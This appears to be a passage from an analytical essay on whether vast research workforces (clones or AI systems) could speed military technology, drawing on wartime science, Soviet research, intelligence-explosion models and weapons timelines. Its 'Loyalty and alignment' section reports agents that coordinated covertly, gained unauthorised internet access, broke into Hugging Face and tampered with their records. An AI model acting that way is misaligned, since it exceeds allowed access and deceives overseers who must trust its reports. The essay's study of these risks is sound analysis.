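Even with the research laboratory at Oak Ridge included, less than a tenth of the money went to research, and much of that paid for equipment. Researchers were also a small share of the workforce. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 129,000 people, including some 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 plant operators. Los Alamos had a few thousand staff by the end of the war, many of them technicians and soldiers.

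The factories also determined when the uranium bomb was ready. Los Alamos finished designing it by February 1945 but did not have enough enriched uranium until July. Having a hundred times as many bomb designers would not have shortened that five-month wait. More researchers might have helped earlier, when nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best. The Army built large plants for two rival methods at a cost of about $500 million each, and better research might have made one of them unnecessary.

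A few exceptional people still made a difference that money could not. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors would start reacting too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned for it. Without another design, the plutonium made at Hanford would have been nearly useless for weapons. The laboratory reorganised around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, and tested a working device within a year. Von Neumann, a consultant there, contributed to the mathematics and the shaping of the explosives.

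This is close to the best use of genius in the model by Agrawal and colleagues, because ordinary specialists could not solve the problem and it held up everything else. Solving it mattered so much because the factories were already there. Germany also had outstanding physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, but it never committed comparable resources and did not get a reactor working.

The Manhattan Project is famous because it succeeded, which makes it a poor guide to the usual result of massing scientists. Nuclear fission had recently been discovered, and the remaining problems turned out to be solvable. By contrast, governments have spent decades and many billions of dollars on controlled fusion without producing a commercial power station.

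### The wartime research office

The United States tried a broader approach through its Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid universities and companies to work on radar, rockets, sonar, penicillin and much else. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of its more than 2,200 contracts, which were worth over $9 billion at 2022 prices, under a third of what the atomic bomb cost. At the height of the war, government money supported the research behind almost one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

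OSRD directed existing scientists towards military problems and gathered many of them in large laboratories, such as the one for radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It produced few new scientists. Before the war, the federal government had paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics feared that government money would restrict their freedom.

To find out what happened to these places afterwards, Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each a particular technology in a particular county. They compared clusters that had received a lot of OSRD work with clusters that had received none. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before 1940. By 1970 the clusters with the most OSRD work were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the others. Doubling OSRD's share of a cluster's patents in the 1940s was associated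 with 20 per cent more patenting in 1960 and 30 per cent more in 1970.

The most extreme case was electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. Patents there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and then grew again to ten times their pre-war level by 1960.

Additional government contracts after the war helped, but the growth did not depend on them. New companies started up or moved in, and they benefited from being near each other. The firms and inventors that had worked for OSRD did not account for most of the growth. As with the German chemists, much of the gain came from people who arrived later.

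These figures cannot separate the effect of the scientists from the effect of the money, because OSRD brought both to the same places. OSRD also chose places with strong universities and companies, which might have pulled ahead anyway. The similar trends before 1940 make that less likely but don't rule it out. A gain for Massachusetts might also have been a loss for some other state, although Gross and Sampat found that American patenting in the technologies OSRD had supported grew faster than foreign patenting after the war. I would expect some of that gap even without OSRD, because the war had wrecked much of German and Japanese industry.

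### Soviet scientists

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a state that built a larger scientific workforce than its main rival. Soviet officials counted 162,500 "scientific workers" in 1950 and 1.37 million in 1980. The US National Science Foundation counted about 650,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1980. The two 1980 totals are not directly comparable, because the Soviet one included university teachers and scholars in the humanities. Western specialists who adjusted for such differences still generally put the Soviet Union ahead by the 1970s.

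The Soviet Union kept pace with the United States in several fields that mattered for military power. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, and a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after them. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. Spies had helped with the first atomic bomb, which closely copied an American design, but the rockets were largely the work of Soviet engineers. Soviet mathematicians and theoretical physicists were among the best in the world.

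The Soviet Union fell behind in computing. In the late 1960s its government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in about 1972. The Soviet microelectronics industry also stayed years behind. Soviet biology suffered from the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support. Across the economy, most Western estimates put productivity growth near zero by the 1980s, although the number of scientists had grown more than eightfold since 1950.

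One explanation is that Soviet factories had little reason to use new ideas. In *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), the economist Joseph Berliner argued that managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, which they could miss if they introduced a new process. No competitor would take their customers if they carried on as before. Weapons factories were different because military inspectors could refuse poor equipment and the government gave these factories the best materials. This explanation fits the contrast between Soviet missiles and consumer goods well, but it explains less about why research itself was weak in some fields.

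Secrecy may also help explain why the Soviet Union fell behind. Military institutes shared little with civilian ones, so different groups probably solved the same problems several times. But secrecy was strictest in nuclear weapons and rocketry, where Soviet research was strongest, so it cannot be the main reason. It may have done more harm by keeping military advances out of the civilian economy.

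Soviet scientists were also isolated. Few could travel freely, foreign journals often reached them late, and Western governments restricted exports of advanced computers and machine tools. Soviet mathematicians were isolated too, yet after 1990 they were good enough to compete with Americans for space in the journals. Isolation seems to have mattered most where scientists needed foreign equipment as well as foreign ideas.

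That points to weak industry as the best explanation for the lag in computing. Chip designers, unlike mathematicians, needed very pure materials and precise machines, which Soviet suppliers often could not provide. The government could make up for weak suppliers in rocket and bomb work by giving a few projects first claim on everything, but it could not do that for the whole economy. Lysenko's influence needs a separate, political explanation.

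For a state with a vast new research workforce, the causes of these results matter more than the totals. Factories that don't adopt new ideas would waste the discoveries of 100,000 von Neumanns as easily as those of a million Soviet scientists. A state that kept its researchers in closed cities, as the Soviet Union did with its bomb designers, could still get excellent weapons from them if it supplied them well.

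### Prison design bureaus

The Soviet Union also provides evidence on whether a state can force scientists to do good work. From about 1930 the secret police ran design bureaus staffed by prisoners, later known as *sharashki*. The aircraft designer Vladimir Petlyakov, arrested in 1937, led work on the Pe-2 bomber in one of them, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked under Tupolev in the same bureau after surviving a labour camp in the Soviet Far East.

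So coercion did not prevent first-rate engineering. The prisoners had better food than in the camps, a clear task and some hope of release, which Petlyakov and Tupolev both won. Many probably also wanted their country to have good aircraft as war approached. Officials could check the engineers' work by flying the aircraft, but a scientist's choice of which problem to study is much harder to check.

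These cases have no comparison group, and people remember the successes. The same police killed many of the specialists they arrested. In January 1938 they shot Ivan Kleimyonov and Georgy Langemak, two leaders of the institute where Korolev had worked on rockets. Tupolev and Petlyakov were already leading designers before their arrest, so their work in prison should be compared with what they and their dead colleagues would have achieved in freedom. On that basis, the Soviet Union almost certainly lost more from the system than it gained.

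### From these cases to a workforce hundreds of times larger

All these changes were much smaller than the ones Dai and Amodei imagine. Twenty-six chemists moved to the United States, and the Soviet Union had at most about twice as many scientists as its rival. For changes this small, the two versions of the research equation give similar results. Doubling the labour raises research speed by 68 per cent if λ is 0.75 and by 52 per cent in the logarithmic version, a difference far too small to find in the Soviet record. With a hundred times the labour, the two results differ about sevenfold.

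Waldinger's result could even reverse if a state added researchers without adding experiments. He measured the value of scientists and buildings when universities had a normal balance of the two. In the formula for research limited by experiments, with σ at 0.5, losing a tenth of either input from an even balance lowers output by about 5 per cent. If a state has 100 times the researchers but no more experiments, losing a tenth of the researchers lowers output by 0.1 per cent, while losing a tenth of the experiments lowers it by almost 10 per cent.

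The benefits to other scientists may not grow in proportion to the number of researchers added, either. The German chemists drew Americans into their fields, but a country has a limited number of people to draw in. A state with millions of added researchers could move some of them into new fields instead, but it would need enough laboratories for them and someone to decide which fields were worth entering.

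The wartime projects are more useful as a guide to what such a state would have to build. Los Alamos could solve the plutonium problem in a year because Hanford was about to produce the metal. If thousands of laboratories solved problems at that rate, the state would need many more plants like Hanford, which took about two years to build and start up even with wartime priority and tens of thousands of construction workers.

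## How the case compares with the debate about AI speeding up research

A state that raised 100,000 clones of John von Neumann would still have roughly 100,000 of them twenty years after they began work. If they found a way to produce more capable children, the first of those children would not start work for another 25 years. AIs that do research could enlarge their own workforce much sooner, because they can work on AI itself. If they halve the computing power each copy needs, the state can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the new version can start work almost immediately. The debate about AI speeding up research is mainly about how strong this feedback loop would be.

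### The condition for acceleration

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the research equation, in which λ measures duplication and β measures exhaustion. Here A stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do. If AI systems do all the research, the condition follows in three steps:

1. Effective research labour equals computing power multiplied by efficiency, so S = C × A.
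2. The growth rate of A is θ × S^λ × A^(−β). Replacing S with C × A gives θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).
3. If computing power stays fixed, this rate rises with A only when λ is greater than β. When the two are equal, growth is steady, and when λ is smaller, growth slows down.

The table compares such a workforce with a fixed one, like a generation of clones. It uses λ = 0.75 and gives the growth rate after A has risen tenfold, with the starting rate set to 1.

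| β | Fixed workforce | Workforce that grows with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2.4 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

The growing workforce always does better, but its progress accelerates only in the first row. Because λ is at most 1, acceleration requires a β below 1, and the estimate for the American economy as a whole is 2.4. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI software being much easier to keep improving than most technologies.

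This model adds researchers without making any of them more capable. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### The case for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the modern case in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They asked whether, if AI did all AI research, its labour would grow fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns. In a second report that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that an intelligence explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

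Eth and Davidson also signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, together with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites estimates of the ratio λ ÷ β, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the ratio stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, fully automated research would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

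That forecast is very sensitive to the ratio. Suppose λ is 0.75 and software efficiency initially triples every year. By the equation above, research becomes ten times as fast after 2.3 years if the ratio is 1.9, and after 6.6 years if it is 1.2. A jump in labour when automation became complete would shorten both times. But by the time research was ten times as fast, software would be about 650 times as efficient if the ratio were 1.9, and 100 million times as efficient if it were 1.2. Nobody knows whether AI software has room for a 100-million-fold improvement, so a ratio of 1.2 supports the case much less than a ratio of 1.9 does.

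AI research is at least a promising field for such a loop. Most of the work happens on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff do it. Better chips also help, and revenue from better AI can pay for more of them, but chip factories take years to build, while software improvements can be used in research right away.

The loop would also change how much of an advantage a lead gives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that any gap between the leader and its rivals could only grow once AI was doing AI research. That is true if growth in software efficiency accelerates. Suppose two states follow the same path six months apart. While efficiency triples each year, the leader's software is 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If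 progress becomes ten times as fast, the same six-month lead makes it 243 times as efficient. But if growth is steady, even if it is fast, the gap stays the same size, and if growth slows, the gap narrows.

### Computing power and other limits

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad, a leading sceptic, among critics who think that arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported premises, either about accelerating growth or about what greater intelligence would achieve in practice. One of his arguments is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and as Ord points out, a player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially rising odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chess can therefore support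 either side, depending on whether progress is measured by ratings or by odds of winning.

Shortages of other inputs are a stronger objection, and the most important of these inputs is computing power. AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, and a million additional researchers would have to share the same supply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models.

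How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are informative. If a technique that works on a small model usually works on a large one, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little computing power. If they have to test near full size, each experiment needs more computing power as models grow. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must be run near full size. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

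Better software may also need larger training runs before it helps. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. A state with brilliant AI researchers and no new chips would then stop advancing. Some evidence suggests that past improvements worked best at large scale, but this may only be because researchers expected ever more computing power and designed for it.

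AI may also speed up some parts of its own development and not others. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training is only about twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up until the part that hasn't improved holds it back. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

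### How long each round takes

The simple equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay in its model and allows for some of the potential gain to be lost.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of what happens when rounds become shorter. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when speed would in theory become infinite. No real process could do this, because the rounds cannot shrink to nothing. Ord shows that if every round takes some minimum time, capability cannot become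 infinite by a particular date, however large the gain from each round.

Some improvements take seconds, such as a change to the software that gives an AI system its tools. Training a new leading model can take three months or more, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI replaced slow human work, settle at a much faster but steady rate once rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and level off as the remaining improvements ran out.

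The feedback loop in which each generation of researchers makes the next more productive dominates the discussion of AI but hardly matters for clones, because a generation of clones takes 25 years. If each generation were twice as productive as the last, productivity would grow by 2.8 per cent a year. If an AI generation took one year, the same doubling would give growth of 100 per cent a year, and if it took three months, productivity would multiply by sixteen each year.

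A state could gain an enormous advantage without any explosion. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the state would get a decade of progress every year. He also warns that measuring progress over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.

### More copies or better ones

The research equation ignores the fact that extra copies do not help with work that none of them can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do with each chip, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. People have to do the remaining tasks. In his main calculation, unlimited AI labour that could do half of the tasks would raise total research effort at most about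 sixfold. If it could do 90 per cent, the limit would be about 370-fold. An intelligence explosion therefore needs both better capability, to raise the limit, and better efficiency, to supply the labour to approach it.

Efficiency and capability each have their own return, which must be above 1. For efficiency, this is the ratio λ ÷ β, adjusted for how much each advance in AI adds to the supply of labour. Tadepalli estimates the return at 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He ran the model many times, varying the values to reflect the uncertainty in the data, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of runs. It never occurred in the fifth of runs where efficiency improved most slowly, and it occurred in 85 per cent of those where efficiency improved fastest.

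The 49 per cent is probably too high as an estimate of the chance of an explosion, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could only make an explosion harder to achieve. The model does show that the most important measurement is how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

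AI companies now use AI throughout their research. Anthropic rates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share rose from 1 per cent in the spring of 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

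These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The share would have to reach 50 per cent to double the pace. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may therefore matter more than the lack of visible acceleration so far.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how close the loop was to sustaining itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their figures, research effort and software efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, and tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For progress to continue without more people or chips, a 7-point gain must make research about three times as productive, which is an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

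The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, but reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, the return was 4.4 per cent a point.

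They also think the return is rising. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of the next research step with its human researchers' choices. Models released in 2025 chose better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much its researchers want to use the agents, but does not measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

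AI systems still fail at parts of the work. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study of four attempts at autonomous research, in which Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found that AI systems had weaknesses in both choosing good ideas and carrying them out. Code counts and productivity surveys largely miss these weaknesses.

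For a state that wants weapons, the kind of progress matters as much as its speed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve its own software, from "broad" ones, which are useful elsewhere. The self-improvement loop requires only narrow capabilities, which AI systems can practise by making millions of attempts and checking the answers automatically. An explosion could therefore produce superhuman AI programmers while the design of engines and sensors advanced at nearly its old pace. Those programmers might later discover how AI can learn from far fewer examples, which would also help in other fields.

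### Loyalty and alignment

Dai's readers immediately saw that a powerful workforce might not do what the state wanted. One warned that young men tend to rebel. Another asked what would happen if the clones decided they were different enough from other people to shape the future according to their own wishes alone. Not everyone objected to that, and one reader would have trusted the physicist Richard Feynman with the decision. A more practical reader suggested raising more children than the project needed and letting the uncommitted ones do something else. If half of them left, the cost of each researcher who stayed would rise from Dai's $10 million to $20 million.

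AI developers face a similar problem, called alignment, in getting an AI system to pursue the goals they intend. They have some advantages over anyone raising clones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems leave extensive records of their work and that developers can monitor them continuously, which human researchers would not accept. Developers can also put a model through thousands of tests before giving it any responsibility, whereas a child's upbringing can't be repeated.

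But clones would have human motives, which parents and governments have long experience of judging. An AI system may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, or hide what it is doing. If a model has a hidden flaw, every copy has it. Clones might similarly share a grievance, because they would share genes and an upbringing. But AI researchers would also be building their own successors, so a disloyal system could pass its aims on to the next one, while clones could not design the minds of the next generation.

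This problem arose in practice in 2026. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately, but agents began coordinating through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that they tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, and warns that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers, where people would struggle to contain them. Agents like these in a military research programme could attack a rival's network without any official having ordered it.

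More automation could make such behaviour easier or harder to catch. Chan and colleagues compare how much oversight AI research needs with how much it gets. AI can take over routine work, which leaves people more time for checking, and it can do some of the checking itself. But it also produces far more work to check, and people who no longer write the code may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes in it. If 5,000 human researchers had to supervise 20 million AI researchers, each would have 4,000 days' worth of work to check every day. They could inspect only a tiny sample and would have to trust other AI systems with the rest.

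People also disagree about whether superhuman AI can be controlled. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine think the first state to build it will be able to control it and will gain power over everyone else. Those who fear human extinction mostly agree about how powerful the AI will be but expect its makers to lose control, in which case the state that wins the race gains nothing.

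### A few leaders with a loyal workforce

Solving alignment would create another danger. A perfectly obedient workforce serves whoever gives it instructions, and that may be a president, a general or the head of a company rather than the state as a whole. Large research programmes have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom can resign, work slowly, leak plans or refuse orders. Clones could do the same, but AI systems loyal to a few leaders would not.

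Chan and colleagues warn that if companies need far fewer human researchers, a handful of people could make the decisions about dangerous technologies with few checks on them. The same could happen in government. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that leaders who automated important state functions would need less cooperation from other people to seize or keep power. A dictator who now depends on officers, officials and engineers could come to depend mainly on whoever maintains the computers.

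A state could reduce this risk by dividing authority over the systems among several institutions, or by designing them to refuse illegal orders. Both measures are meant to limit what the state's leaders can do, but leaders who feared falling behind a rival might see the limits as a handicap. Chan and colleagues suggest more modest steps, such as confidential reports to government on how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems undermine the people supervising them. Such reports would help if the danger came from a company, but would do little if it came from the government.

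### Clones, emulations and AI systems compared

The three kinds of researcher differ enormously in cost. Dai's $10 million for each clone, spread over a forty-year career, comes to about $700 a day before salary and equipment. A brain emulation that needed 20,000 AI chips, each rented at an assumed $2 an hour, would cost almost $1 million a day. An AI system that used 500,000 tokens for a day's research, at an assumed $20 per million tokens, would cost $10, or $1 to $100 across the range of 50,000 to 5 million tokens. These figures leave out the cost of developing the technology, and the three kinds of researcher would not be equally able.

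| | Cloned researchers | Brain emulations | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About 25 years from the first births, plus the time needed to make cloning safe | Unknown, since nobody has fully emulated even a worm | Already do part of the work, but not yet a researcher's whole job |
| Cost per head for a day's work | About $700 | About $1 million on today's chips | About $1 to $100 |
| Speed (human = 1) | 1 | 10 to 1,000 in Dai's proposals | 10 to 100 in Amodei's estimate |
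| Growth | Almost none for a generation | Rises with computing power and with more efficient emulation software | Rises with computing power and software, and may accelerate if λ exceeds β |
| Visibility to rivals | High, because 100,000 children would grow up in ordinary families for two decades | Rivals could see large data centres but not count the copies | Rivals could see data centres but might miss a sudden gain in software |
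| Control | Familiar human motives, but clones can refuse, leak or emigrate | The state could test a saved copy and rerun it, but experience may change its loyalties | Easy to monitor and copy, but hidden flaws would spread to every copy and perhaps to successors |

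## From discoveries to weapons in service

Whichever kind of researcher a state obtained, its armed forces would gain nothing from a discovery until someone had turned it into equipment, made enough of that equipment and taught soldiers to use it. Researchers do only part of this work, and test pilots, welders, budget officials and sergeants do much of the rest.

### One aircraft, from equation to squadron

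In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. Soviet authorities saw no military value in it and let him publish it openly. The US Air Force translated it in 1971, and four years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft company Lockheed, realised he could use it to predict how strongly an aircraft would show up on radar. Lockheed used it to design the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, which bombed Baghdad on the opening night of the 1991 Gulf War.

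| Stage | Dates | Length | Would more researchers shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a use for the finding | 1962 to 1975 | 13 years | Greatly, because the answer was already in print |
| Designing and building a prototype | April 1976 to December 1977 | 20 months | Partly |
| Testing it and deciding to go ahead | December 1977 to November 1978 | 11 months | Little |
| Designing and building the first F-117 | November 1978 to June 1981 | 31 months | Partly |
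| Flight tests and preparing the first unit | June 1981 to October 1983 | 28 months | Slightly, if the design had fewer faults |
| Producing all 59 aircraft | 1982 to 1990 | About 8 years | Little, unless they made the design easier to build |
| Training pilots and working out tactics | Alongside production | Several years | Little, because pilots need hours in the air |

An AI system that had read all of the physics literature would have saved the most time at the start, when it might have connected Ufimtsev's equations with aircraft design in weeks.

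The gains shrink once a discovery has to be turned into a weapon. The F-117 took 90 months from the prototype contract to the first operational unit, and design and construction took 51 of them. If extra researchers had made those two stages ten times as fast, the programme would still have taken 44 months, about half the actual time. Even this estimate is generous, because Lockheed spent much of the 51 months cutting and assembling metal.

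AI has already produced a similar imbalance in materials science. Generous and colleagues note that chemists were finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year when an AI system predicted nearly 400,000, or 160 years' worth. Such compounds could matter for tank armour, stealth coatings and hypersonic missiles. But each prediction is only a formula, so chemists still have to make the compound and engineers have to test whether it withstands use on a tank.

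### How long weapons usually take

Lockheed developed the F-117 quickly, with a small team and with engines and flight controls borrowed from existing aircraft. Major defence programmes now take nearly 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability, according to Bain's *Engineering Speed Is Reshaping Defense Competition* (2026) and a 2025 figure from the US Government Accountability Office. The F-35, a later stealth fighter, took almost 14 years from its main development contract in 2001 to its first operational squadron, and the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until 2024. Even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues.

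British programmes have had similar trouble. The UK Defence Journal reports that the navy expected its first new aircraft carrier in 2012 and got it in 2017. The army ordered 589 Ajax armoured vehicles for delivery by 2017, but noise and vibration made the few it had received unfit to deploy. Good engineers could probably have predicted some of this vibration, but they would still have needed to test the vehicle by driving it across country with soldiers inside.

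The defence scholar Alach compared successive generations of fighters, tanks and cruisers and found that each took longer to arrive than the last and improved on it by less.

Some of the delay comes from management, and adding researchers could lengthen it. Bain blames many delays on how companies organise their engineers, and says the leading firms have cut engineering time by as much as half with smaller teams, quicker prototypes and designs that take manufacturing into account from the start. Bain sells advice on this sort of reorganisation, so that figure is probably a best case.

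Officials can also hold up a good idea for years. British government scientists at Malvern did the fundamental work on thermal imaging, which shows objects by their heat, in the late 1950s. According to the Defence Science Advisory Council's *MOD Science and Technology Spending Level Report* (2013), they met "vigorous opposition" because the armed forces had stated no clear need for it. Britain did not have a world-leading capability until the 1980s. The Council also describes a "valley of death" between research and development, where promising ideas run out of money because each stage costs more than the last. The National Audit Office's *The Management of Defence Research and Technology* noted that there was little evidence of British research reaching equipment, and attributed the problem partly to a gap between the research and equipment budgets. More discoveries would not close that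 gap. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Maximising Benefit from Defence Research* (2006), up to 83 per cent of the British defence research budget was already committed when each financial year began.

War can remove much of this delay. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Council says, the ministry met urgent requests from the front in less than a year. JAPCC's *Bending the 'Hufnagel'*, from a NATO centre for air power, also cites rapid wartime deployments as proof that quick purchases are possible. The British items included body armour, bomb detectors and a heavily armoured troop carrier, and the Council stresses that they drew on research from earlier years. A state with a huge research workforce could build up a large stock of tested designs in peacetime and put the simpler ones into service quickly in a crisis. It could not do this with submarines, because they take too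 long to build. The first of America's new Columbia class will have taken 11 years if the navy has it ready in 2031 as planned.

### Research spending and equipment quality

The best statistical evidence on the whole path from discoveries to weapons in service measures spending, not the number of researchers. In *The Effect of Defence R&D on Military Equipment Quality*, Middleton, Bowns and colleagues (2006) used published information to score the equipment of ten nations from 1971 to 2005, and compared the scores with each nation's spending on defence research and development back to 1951. Nations that spent more had better equipment. The scores were most closely related to spending 10 to 25 years earlier.

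The UK government's *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2005) describes what is probably the same research, though it counts 11 nations and gives a lag of 5 to 30 years. It adds that spending buys a lead, measured in years, over equipment available on the open market, subject to a "sharp law of diminishing returns". If, purely as an illustration, each doubling of spending added two years to that lead, a hundredfold increase, which is between six and seven doublings, would add about 13 years.

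Ten nations are a small sample, and the richer ones spend more on everything, including training, factories and the equipment itself. The lag is also hard to estimate, because a country that spent heavily 20 years ago usually spent heavily 10 years ago too, and the statistics cannot easily show which year's money paid for a better tank. Keith Hartley, one of the four researchers, later wrote in *Defence R&D Spending* (2011) that China, Russia, Israel and several other countries publish no figures on defence research, and that nobody has a measure of what defence spending ultimately produces. Equipment scores are a poor substitute. DRDC's *Defence Output Measures* (2011), a study for Canada's defence research agency, similarly notes that measures of capability do not show how much the capability is worth.

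The finding is still a useful starting point. Under ordinary conditions, a state that increased its research today should expect most of the improvement in its forces one or two decades later. A faster workforce could shorten the research part of that lag, but Middleton and colleagues' figures do not show how large that part is.

### Undersea sensing and the Columbia class

A long delay matters less when the weapon's target will stay in service even longer, as the missile submarines in Pruet and colleagues' undersea-sensing example will. The tenfold rate of progress from 2030 is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues give no evidence that AI will achieve it, and say that nobody can yet reliably forecast AI's effect on science.

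On that assumption, undersea sensing reaches the level in 2040 that planners had expected in 2130. The navy plans to build 12 boats and keep each one for 42 years. If the last enters service in about 2042, it will retire in about 2084. Before that boat had gone on patrol, undersea sensing would therefore already be 46 years beyond the level planners had expected when it retired. This is close to the fifty years that Pruet and colleagues give.

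The result changes if research effort jumps once and then stays constant while discoveries get harder to make. The table applies the rates of decline in research productivity used earlier.

| Progress in the 2030s | Baseline-years gained | Level reached in 2040 | Compared with the last boat's retirement in 2084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as fast throughout | 100 | That expected in 2130 | 46 years beyond |
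| Productivity falls 3% a year | 46 | That expected in 2076 | 8 years short |
| Productivity falls 5% a year | 36 | That expected in 2066 | 18 years short |
| Productivity falls 6.8% a year | 30 | That expected in 2060 | 24 years short |

In the last three rows, the designers' expectations hold until after 2040, but the designers would have far less time to respond than they had planned.

Baseline-years are also a poor guide to the range of a sensor. One way to find a submarine is to detect the small distortion its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion fades with the cube of the distance, so a detector has to be a thousand times as sensitive to work ten times as far away, and natural magnetic noise may hide the signal before it reaches that distance. Pruet and colleagues mention that superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, make extremely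 sensitive magnetic detectors but need intense cooling. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be much easier to use at sea. AI has shown some promise in the search for one, but no breakthrough has been confirmed.

The detectors would then have to be built. One with a range of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, so a million square kilometres of ocean would need more than 3,000 of them, with power, communications and protection from fishing nets. If the research was finished in 2035 and the system took the usual 12 years to enter service, it would start work in 2047, when the first Columbia boat would have 26 years of service left. Slow manufacturing would therefore delay the threat to the Columbia class for years, but not for the rest of its service life, provided the sensors worked well enough to matter. It is much harder to say whether they could find every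 submarine at once.

### The Gulf War argument

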